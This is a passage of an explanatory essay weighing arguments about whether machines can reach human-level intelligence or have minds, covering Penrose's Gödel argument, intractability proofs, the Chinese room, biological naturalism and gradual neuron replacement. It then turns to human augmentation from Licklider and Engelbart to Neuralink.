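Near the end of their paper, they make the more important concession that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. This ability is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical mechanism copes with such processes without anyone giving it a complete mathematical model. If a brain can do this, it is unclear why no manufactured mechanism could.

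Their best available answer is that computers can only run mathematical models, and brains do not run them. But a program need not contain a model of everything it will meet. A machine's learning rule can be quite short, and its later behaviour then depends on its experience, as Turing intended for his child machine. Someone still has to find a good enough rule, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that people can, whether they write the model themselves or leave a training algorithm to produce it. They may be right, but this is a doubt about human ingenuity, and appealing to ergodicity does little to support it.

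These materialists are also pessimistic because much human skill operates below consciousness, and they believe that no training data for it could ever be available. This is a serious practical difficulty for some skills, since nobody can write down how they keep their balance, but a robot can produce its own data by practising.

These materialists make the testable prediction that machines will fail a test if examiners keep renewing it with material no machine saw in training, because machines will not cope with such unfamiliar sequences. But they already accept that current models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to keep out training data, which is hard to reconcile with outright failure. They also grant that audits of flawed benchmarks do not show that the abilities are missing.

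### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Penrose's objection is about computability itself. He developed an argument that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961, and its starting point is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if nobody could ever use it to derive both a statement and the statement's negation. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. The argument applies this to a mathematician:

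1. Suppose that some formal system *F*, which a computer could run, proves everything the mathematician can establish by reasoning.
2. The mathematician can see that *F* is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove that *F* is consistent.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that *F* cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.

Since *F* could be any such system, no program captures the mathematician's reasoning. Penrose infers that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, not that the mind is non-physical. If he is right, step two of the argument for human-level machines is false even though materialism is true.

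The usual reply is that the mathematician may not know that *F* is consistent. Campero and colleagues, who classify the argument as an objection to machine consciousness, summarise it as the claim that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems. That is plausible for many systems, but the argument requires people to recognise the consistency of the particular system that matches their own reasoning. Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *F* cannot prove its own consistency, and *F* can prove that conditional statement as well. The mathematician therefore gains an advantage over *F* only by knowing that *F* is in fact consistent.

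It seems possible to see that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, because they are few and easy to understand. But a system that matched all of a person's mathematical reasoning might run to billions of lines, and a mathematician who read them all could not see whether they contained a contradiction. Feeling sure that a system is consistent is not enough either. The logician Gottlob Frege believed his axioms were consistent until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

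Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they can establish beyond doubt. But a mathematician would still have to know that the whole body of conclusions they would ever regard as beyond doubt is free of contradictions. Programs can also make mistakes and correct them. If a program's conclusions sometimes conflict, they do not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what the program can output.

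Even if the argument is sound, a machine could have the limitation that Gödel described and still prove theorems as well as a good mathematician. The limitation concerns proving that a description of one's own reasoning is consistent, which is not something people do.

### Quantum effects in a warm brain

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that his non-computable process takes place in the brain's microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In quantum mechanics, a particle or molecule can be in a superposition, a combination of several states that differ in position or shape. They suggest that superpositions in microtubules last until an effect connected with gravity collapses them into a single state, and that no algorithm can calculate the outcome.

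Contact with surrounding molecules quickly destroys the quantum effects of a superposition, a process called decoherence. This is why engineers usually cool quantum computers and isolate them from their surroundings. A brain is warm and wet, and the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take milliseconds to respond to one another, about ten billion times longer.

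Hameroff, with Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in the theory. They calculated that, without shielding, the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, or at most a tenth of a millisecond. They suggested that structures inside the cell might shield the microtubules and make it last longer. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether living cells provide protection that would be difficult to engineer.

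Even durable superpositions would not be enough for Penrose's view, because ordinary computers can simulate standard quantum effects, though slowly. He also needs new physics, in which collapse follows a rule that no algorithm can reproduce, and evidence that neurons use such collapses to think. Nobody has found either. The Gödel argument was supposed to justify looking for them, but it gives little reason to do so without the claim that people can know their own consistency.

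### A proof about learning from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a formal proof that even if thinking is computation, learning a human-like program from examples of human behaviour could take impossibly long. They grant computationalism for the sake of argument, so they accept that the right program exists. They dispute step three, the claim that people can obtain it.

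Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ instead, larger problems soon take too long to solve. For a problem of size 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer running a billion steps a second would finish in a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about forty trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

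Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations and human responses. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. There is a finite set *B* of possible behaviours, and a smaller set *Bₛ* of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

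Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. If people might do two out of eight possible things, that chance is one in four. ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. It can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/*n* as situations become more complicated. Her method only has to succeed with a probability, δ(*n*), that meets the same weak condition.

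The proof that this is intractable works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives samples from a distribution that pairs each string with a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver knows that either a short, efficient program predicts the digit perfectly or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss, and must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would give efficient solutions to a vast range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

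Now suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. After repeating this several times, she would keep the program that did best. If it clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, none does. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so if that is impossible, her learning method is impossible too.

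Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because people use each across an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build the parts separately and assemble them, since that would itself be an efficient way to obtain the whole.

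### The distribution in the proof

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between van Rooij and colleagues' proof and its conclusion. They introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

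The reduction depends on this change because Dr Ingenia solves Perfect-vs-Chance by giving her method samples that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might learn nothing from these samples. She then could not use it to solve the hard problem, and there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn *every* distribution of this kind. Computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are impractical to learn from examples. Cryptographers rely on something similar when they design hash functions, which scramble a message into output that looks random even though a short program produced it.

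Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. To show why this matters, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like cognition" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. Every step still follows, yet a neural network was classifying those images successfully by 2012. A similar substitution would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

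Successful learning programs also start with assumptions, called inductive biases, that suit their material. Networks for recognising images, for example, apply the same small filters to every part of a picture, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Biases like this make particular functions much easier to learn, though they don't help with arbitrary ones. Nobody knows whether engineers could find biases good enough for the whole of human cognition.

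A defender might try to repair the proof by noting that people can follow arbitrary instructions, including those for a hash function, so some human behaviour would be as hard to learn as the hardest distribution in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include their written working. Without it, the problem may be hard only because someone has hidden what the learner needs, as when a spy enciphers messages with a secret key. The data might also contain the instructions themselves, as ordinary computer code.

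Guerzhoy's criticism seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues gave Dr Ingenia perfect data to make her task easier than any real engineer's, but they also asked her to learn distributions that no real engineer faces. Their result therefore does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. It also does not show that current systems must be far from human-like, since people can find out how human-like those systems are only by testing them.

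Guerzhoy has not shown that human behaviour can be learned efficiently, and does not claim to. Proving that it can't be would first require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that AGI is not inevitable just because a suitable program exists, a point Guerzhoy accepts.

### Computing that depends on its material

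The remaining objection is practical. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) argues that brains make such good use of their particular material that reproducing what they do in a very different one would take more resources than anyone could supply.

Philosophers call a process medium independent if it does not matter what the process is made of. Morse code is an example, because the difference between a dot and a dash can be one of light, sound or marks on paper. Many philosophers regard all computation as medium independent in principle. Chirimuuta asks what is feasible in practice, and calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

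- Some formal description of the system can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material.
- The description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

"Feasibly" means with the resources that people can reasonably expect to have, without speculative technologies. Chirimuuta argues that a brain does not meet both conditions at once. An artificial neural network is feasible to run, but it represents little more than the brain's electrical signals and leaves out most of the chemistry, including processes that affect how quickly animals learn. A model of every relevant molecule might explain what a brain does, but it would need far too much computing power. Researchers cannot extend simulations of this kind even to the circuit behind one cognitive task.

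The argument for expecting this is evolutionary. A person can send signals with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position conveys one bit. If an observer can distinguish sixteen angles, each position conveys four bits. The second code conveys more with the same arm but is misread more often. It also depends on how an arm moves, so it would not work with a lamp that is only on or off. A digital computer resembles the first code because it uses two ranges of voltage and ignores almost everything else about its components. It also uses energy to run fans and other equipment that keep factors such as temperature from interfering.

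Chirimuuta argues that evolution selected against this waste. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection therefore favoured nervous systems that used whatever their cells already did. Much of the brain's signalling happens through local chemical reactions that take little energy. Neurons use electrical impulses, which take more, when a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time. A system that exploits so many properties of its material will be hard to copy in any other material.

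This is a good explanation of why brains are efficient. Chirimuuta cites estimates that a brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about two megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because a cluster may be doing work for thousands of people at once. Animals also had to save energy because they had to find their own food. A company with access to a power station can run a much less efficient machine, so the fact that digital thinking needed too much energy to evolve does not show that it is too expensive to build.

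It is also unclear how much of the chemistry a copy would need. A number in a computer's memory may be able to do what a chemical crossing a synapse does. Chirimuuta treats the necessary level of detail as an open question in neuroscience, and cites a 2018 study in which a drastically simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The study modelled one small circuit, which may not be typical. The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects more generally that the physical properties of neurons can affect how they process information without the computation itself depending on those properties. Chirimuuta replies that independence in principle makes little difference if the alternative to neurons would require a data centre the size of Asia.

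Nobody has yet worked out whether it would. Chirimuuta suggests estimating how much computing power it would take to model one neural circuit with both its chemical and electrical signals. This could show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply, which might grow, or a requirement too large for any foreseeable technology to meet. It might also show whether analogue or quantum computers would do better.

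The argument implies that a chemically detailed copy of a human brain is unlikely to run on digital hardware in the near term. Chirimuuta goes further and says that human-like AGI is not feasible on such hardware at all. Here "human-like AGI" means a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness, because it approximates the brain's own processes. The conclusion does not cover machines that work differently. Chirimuuta allows that artificial neural networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that people might reasonably call intelligence. If such a network performed as well as people do, it would have human-level intelligence, regardless of the resources needed to run it.

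## Materialists who accept machine intelligence but doubt machine minds

Some materialists accept that a computer could match people at every cognitive task, but deny that running a program would make it understand or feel anything. The best-known argument for this view is the Chinese room, which John Searle (1932–2025) devised.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. When a story says that a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, readers infer that he did not eat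 it. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants.

Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. They call these a script (the background information), a story and some questions, but he does not know this.
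3. He has rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and for choosing which characters to send back.
4. Eventually his replies are as good as a native speaker's.
5. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
6. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

He also answers questions about English stories. To someone outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. Searle concluded that a program supplies syntax (rules for handling symbols) but not semantics (what the symbols are about). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrow conclusion was that a program may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot make it really understand.

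### Is anything else in the room?

The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

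That last inference is doubtful. A laptop can simulate a second computer, and the simulated computer may open files that the laptop's own software cannot read. Similarly, something inside the man might have an ability that he lacks. Searle considered a version of this in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the English subsystem knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbols follow which. This reply assumes that the Chinese subsystem knows no more than the man does when he follows the rules, which his critics deny.

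Searle's better point was that correct answers do not prove that the system understands. He added that a stomach also has inputs and outputs and can be described as running a program, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. His critics therefore need to explain which systems understand and why. Without that explanation, the systems reply shows only that his argument is incomplete.

The thought experiment also relies on the intuition that nothing in the process understands Chinese, though nobody has any experience of such a process. If the program took a trillion steps to produce an answer, and the man performed one step a second without sleeping, each answer would take him about 32,000 years.

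Another objection, the robot reply, is that the symbols mean nothing because the computer has never dealt with a hamburger. If engineers put it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle thought anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he does not know this and goes on matching shapes. Searle again assumes that if the man inside does not understand, nothing does, so this answer is no stronger than his answer to the systems reply.

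Searle also discussed a program that simulates the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. In his example, a man takes the computer's place and opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the pattern of firing, but Searle denied that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. He said the simulation copies only the form of the brain's activity and leaves out its power to cause mental states.

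Searle held that machines can think, because people are machines that think. He said an artefact with a sufficiently similar nervous system could think too. A different chemistry might also work, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. He regarded this as an empirical question, but he did not identify the properties of brain tissue that produce understanding.

### What living tissue might add

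In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the British neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not appeal to a special life force or insist that life must be based on carbon. He leaves open the possibility of a conscious artefact, but thinks it would probably have to be more like a brain or a living thing than today's computers are.

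Seth begins with metabolism, the chemistry by which cells obtain and use energy. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but he argues that brains have no such division between software and hardware. He cites a 2023 study according to which some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, a nerve impulse can both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive.

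Another property is self-maintenance, or autopoiesis. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own components and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, whereas a car factory produces cars but not itself.

Seth connects this to experience through predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain guesses the causes of its sensory signals and uses its errors to improve the guesses. He thinks these guesses are the contents of experience. Some of them are about the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits, which could explain why emotions feel good or bad. Single cells also regulate themselves, so he sees no clear level at which the mental process ends and the machinery supporting it begins.

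The free energy principle gives this idea a mathematical form. In a standard version,

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *s* is a sensory signal and *p*(*s*) is how probable that signal is for this kind of creature. *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the creature's guess about the cause of the signal falls short of the best possible guess. The term −ln *p*(*s*) is the surprise, and its long-run average is the entropy of the creature's sensory signals. Suppose an animal senses a normal temperature 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous fever once in 10,000 readings. The surprise is about 0.01 for the normal reading and 9.2 for the fever. Since *F* is never smaller than the surprise, an animal that keeps *F* low stays mostly in states it can survive in. Under some further assumptions, *F* can be treated as prediction error, so Seth can describe cells and brains as doing versions of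 the same thing.

The last property is continuous time. The result of a digital computation depends only on the order of its steps, so a program that stops for a year between two steps will still give the same answer. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, report Buonomano's argument that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, and that a process which can stop without affecting its result cannot produce the feeling of time passing. But the possibility of a pause does not show that there is no experience while the program is running. If a simulated person had experiences, stopping the program might suspend them, and the person would notice no gap.

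Seth describes real differences between brains and computers, but he gives less support for the claim that they matter to consciousness. The need to regulate a living body may explain why people have the emotions they do, but this does not show that only living things can have emotions. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. For example, rivers and analogue circuits also change in continuous time.

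### Simulated rain and simulated sums

A programmer could include metabolism and self-maintenance in a simulation of a brain. Seth argues that this would not be enough, because a simulation usually lacks the causal powers of the thing it represents. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get wet, and simulated metabolism would not keep a cell alive.

A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* offers the counterexample that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation can reproduce it, so the disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like addition or rain, which a simulation does not reproduce. Neither comparison can settle that question.

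Intelligence is easier to classify. A program that accurately simulates a strong chess player will play strong chess. Seth says that intelligence is broadly about what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be real intelligence. He also raises the more speculative possibility that some biological forms of intelligence can't be simulated accurately enough.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

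The main argument against this kind of biological naturalism uses a thought experiment in which silicon gradually replaces neurons. Chalmers (1995) used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to defend the claim that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers defines functional organisation as the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, and between those parts and the system's inputs and outputs. If he is right, two systems that share this pattern in enough detail would have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

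Suppose this is false, and that a silicon duplicate of a woman's brain would have no experience at all. Now imagine that surgeons replace her neurons one at a time while she watches a loud, colourful basketball game. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so she behaves throughout as she would have done without the surgery. Her experience must disappear somewhere along the way, and Chalmers considers two possibilities:

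- **It disappears suddenly.** One replacement, out of roughly 86 billion, removes a whole field of vivid experience. It is hard to believe that a single neuron could make so much difference.
- **It fades.** Halfway through, the colours and noise are faint to her, but she still says that they are vivid. Her thinking works as well as before, yet she is completely wrong about what she is experiencing.

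Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that the silicon duplicate would be fully conscious. In a related argument, a switch moves control back and forth between part of a brain and a silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experiences would "dance" between them without the person noticing. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism because he does not think experience is just functional organisation. A materialist can use the replacement argument without accepting that view.

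Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question, since experience would change during the surgery if consciousness depends on the material. People also often fail to notice changes in what they see. But missing one change in a scene is a much smaller error than being wrong about the vividness of everything one sees and hears, so fading experience remains strange. The woman's testimony cannot show whether her experience fades, because the chips ensure that she will say the same things either way.

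### The duplicate that may be impossible

Seth responds mainly by rejecting the premise that a silicon chip could do everything a neuron does. Nitric oxide, for example, is a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes, and the philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. A chip would also have to reproduce the effects of electric fields, precise timing and the cell's metabolism. If it could not, the woman's behaviour would change as the surgery went on, and there would be no puzzle about how her experience could disappear while her behaviour stayed the same.

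This response is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true both that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences and that the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. A biological naturalist could therefore accept the principle but deny that it ever applies to silicon.

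The premise is more plausible if the chip does not have to be perfect. Neurons are noisy, so a chip that differed from the original by less than the original's normal variation might leave the woman behaving as she ordinarily would, and the puzzle would return. Whether anyone can make such a chip is a question about physics and engineering. Cao's examples show that it would be very difficult, but they do not prove it is impossible.

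Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation in fine detail. A machine could reach human-level intelligence with a completely different organisation, and the argument would give no reason to think that machine conscious.

### Which claims about biology can be tested

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) divides biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. According to Type B, biology matters because it allows some kind of information processing that no other material can support.

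They argue that Type A cannot be tested. Scientists ultimately rely on reports and other behaviour to tell whether someone is conscious of something. If a chip takes over part of a patient's brain and processes the same information, the patient will give the same reports, so no experiment could show that experience has gone. They mention a blind patient who reported simple visual percepts when researchers stimulated the visual cortex through electrodes. If Type A is true, the patient might have reported these percepts without experiencing them.

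Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could still be true. Its opponents face the same difficulty, because if the patient would say "I can see" with or without experience, saying it does not prove that experience remains. A functionalist can reply that scientists already trust such reports from everyone else, but a Type A naturalist will answer that everyone else has a biological brain. Searle's water-pipe example fits Type A, since he allows the pipes to copy the pattern of firing but still denies that they understand.

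Type B is testable. Klatzmann and Doerig say its defenders must show that any feature they propose is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. They find little evidence that any feature meets both conditions. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive input, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same.

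They apply this standard to chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to small differences. A digital model cannot follow the exact path of a chaotic brain for long, because it rounds its numbers. But weather is chaotic too, and models that cannot forecast a particular day months ahead can still reproduce the climate. Someone who thinks chaos matters for consciousness needs to explain why consciousness would depend on the exact path, and then test that explanation.

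Seth's rejection of the replacement argument fits Type B, because he doubts that silicon could do what neurons do. His remarks on simulation are closer to Type A, since he says that even an exact simulation would be certain to produce consciousness only if computation is sufficient for it. Type B gives less support than Type A to someone who accepts human-level machines. If living tissue can process information in ways that no computer can, this might limit a machine's performance as well as its consciousness, whereas Type A implies no limit on performance.

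### What a group of experts thought

In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible in principle (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The 66 who answered gave a median estimate of 90 per cent and a mean of 86.4 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent.

The group consisted of 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them through digital-minds research groups, AI organisations, academic networks and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They warn that the sample probably includes too many people who consider digital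 minds plausible or important. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what philosophers or neuroscientists generally believe.

The wording also leaves some doubt, because "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature, an issue that came up in the written answers. Biological naturalists could accept that digital minds are logically possible while denying that anyone could build one. Participants' reasons in favour included the gradual replacement argument and the idea that the brain's functions matter more than its material. Sceptics doubted that the right computation would be enough for experience, or suspected that experience needs a biological basis. The survey records how persuasive this group found the familiar arguments but adds no independent evidence that they are sound.

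Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, have built a mathematical model that shows how much the estimated probability of machine consciousness depends on the choice of theory. They combined different degrees of confidence in rival theories of consciousness with different readings of the evidence about current language models. The resulting probability that such a system has the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. They stress that these figures illustrate the effect of the assumptions and are not empirical estimates.

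### What depends on the answer

If Searle or Seth is right, a computer could do everything a human colleague does without having a mind. But if Chalmers is right, a sufficiently detailed electronic copy of a brain would have a mind, and it might be possible to harm that copy.

The same dispute affects anyone who might have part of their brain replaced. On Chalmers's view, if surgeons replaced a woman's visual cortex with a perfect functional duplicate, she would go on seeing as before. On Type A biological naturalism, she might describe a sunset accurately and sincerely without having any visual experience of it, and neither she nor her doctors could find out.

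None of this changes the standard for human-level intelligence. A program can keep a firm's accounts as well as a person does, whether or not it understands what money is.

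## Whether augmentation would follow: the arguments for and against

People who expect human-level machines often expect augmented humans too, and treat augmentation as a consequence of building such machines. They could mean that materialism logically implies augmentation, that the technology behind human-level AI would also provide it, or that enough people would pay for it.

If thinking is a physical process, as materialism holds, a physical device can take part in it. That alone doesn't show that augmentation would follow. Hearts are physical too, and pacemakers keep many of them beating properly, but healthy runners don't have pacemakers fitted to win races. Whether a device would improve a healthy brain depends on how brains work. Even if it would, an operation might not be worthwhile, given the risks and the alternatives.

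How much human-level AI would help with neural augmentation, technically, depends on how engineers reach it. If they copy a brain, they will have to learn what its signals do, and much of that knowledge would help someone who designs implants. A program that learns from text provides no such knowledge. It might help interpret the signals from electrodes, and a very capable machine might speed up neuroscience, but somebody would still have to implant the electrodes safely.

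The evidence of demand is mixed. Venture capital investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion in the decade to 2025, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint published in early 2026. These figures include brain stimulators as well as BCIs, and do not separate enhancement from medicine. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until implants can augment their intelligence. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, suggests that Wang may be relying on capabilities that do not work as he imagines.

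Most people who have brain implants today are patients. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on the ethics of brain implants, the researcher Anders Sandberg says that the most compelling use so far is to replace lost functions. He adds that upgrading an implant, unlike upgrading a phone, means going to hospital to have the old one removed. The need for surgery would matter a great deal if implants went out of date as quickly as phones do.

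### Joining people and computers without surgery

The idea of augmenting people with computers is older than any practical brain implant. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". In 1957 he tried to record how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then took only a few seconds to see what he needed to know.

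A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how much a machine could help with work like this. If it does a fraction *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

With *p* = 0.85 and a machine ten times as fast as Licklider, *S* is about 4.3. Even an infinitely fast machine would raise *S* only to about 6.7, because he would still have to do the other 15 per cent himself. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, though he feared he was typical.

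Licklider wanted people to set the goals, propose hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the calculating, plotting and searching. To connect the two, he suggested a desk-top display that both could write on, a large wall display for teams, and perhaps speech recognition. These all use the eyes, hands and voice, so his case for augmentation does not support doing it surgically.

Engelbart proposed a different mechanism in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that a person's abilities belong to a system made up of the person, their language, tools and methods, and their training in using them. On this view, anyone who functions well in a modern society is already considerably augmented. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem,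 so the tool does not have to be inside the body.

Engelbart's example was a writing machine that would retype printed words elsewhere when the writer passed a stylus over them. This would save some typing, but he expected a larger effect. If rearranging a draft took almost no effort, people could write down their thoughts in any order and sort them out afterwards, which would let them handle more complicated ideas. Word processors have largely proved him right. His example also shows a limitation of Amdahl's law, which assumes that the work stays the same when part of it becomes faster.

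### Amplified intelligence as a second route

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create intelligence greater than any human's, and that AI was only one way to do it. He called the alternative intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Even in 1993, he said, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

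Most of his proposals did not involve implants. They included better software for teams, human-computer partnerships in art and chess, and the internet. For direct links to the brain, he distinguished three cases:

- A link carrying about 100 bits a second would be very useful to some stroke patients. Surgeons might not need to choose its target neurons precisely, since people can learn to use an imperfect connection.
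- A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes very accurately.
- A fast link in addition to the brain's existing pathways would be "vastly more intractable". Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow to use such a link.

The last case matters most for augmenting a healthy person, and Vinge's own assessment of it undermines his claim that amplification is easier. Anyone who starts with a human being doesn't have to invent general intelligence, but a working system can be very hard to extend if it has no documentation and no built-in way to connect new parts, and the human brain evolved with neither.

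The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more optimistic. He predicts that microscopic devices in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to computers elsewhere. He thinks of the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, in which lower levels detect simple features such as edges and higher levels recognise abstract ones such as irony. The computers would add further levels. Kurzweil compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which he says made language and art possible. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, calls Kurzweil's scenario "fusion" and contrasts it with "replacement", in which self-improving software surpasses biological humans.

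Kurzweil's mechanism would do far more than speed up existing thought, but it requires an adult brain to use levels that were not there when the brain developed. A child's cortex grows and learns as a whole over many years. Nobody has shown that an adult's cortex can absorb an artificial extension in the same way. The comparison with evolution doesn't show this either, because evolution never added cortex to an adult.

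### Musk's faster link

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and he wants its implants to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024. It lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant restores control he lost in an accident, but Musk regards such devices as a step towards joining human and artificial intelligence.

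Musk argues that people already depend on their phones and computers but communicate with them too slowly. Someone who types sixty words a minute produces about six characters a second. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, because readers can guess much of what comes next. The typist therefore sends about six bits a second to a machine that can receive billions.

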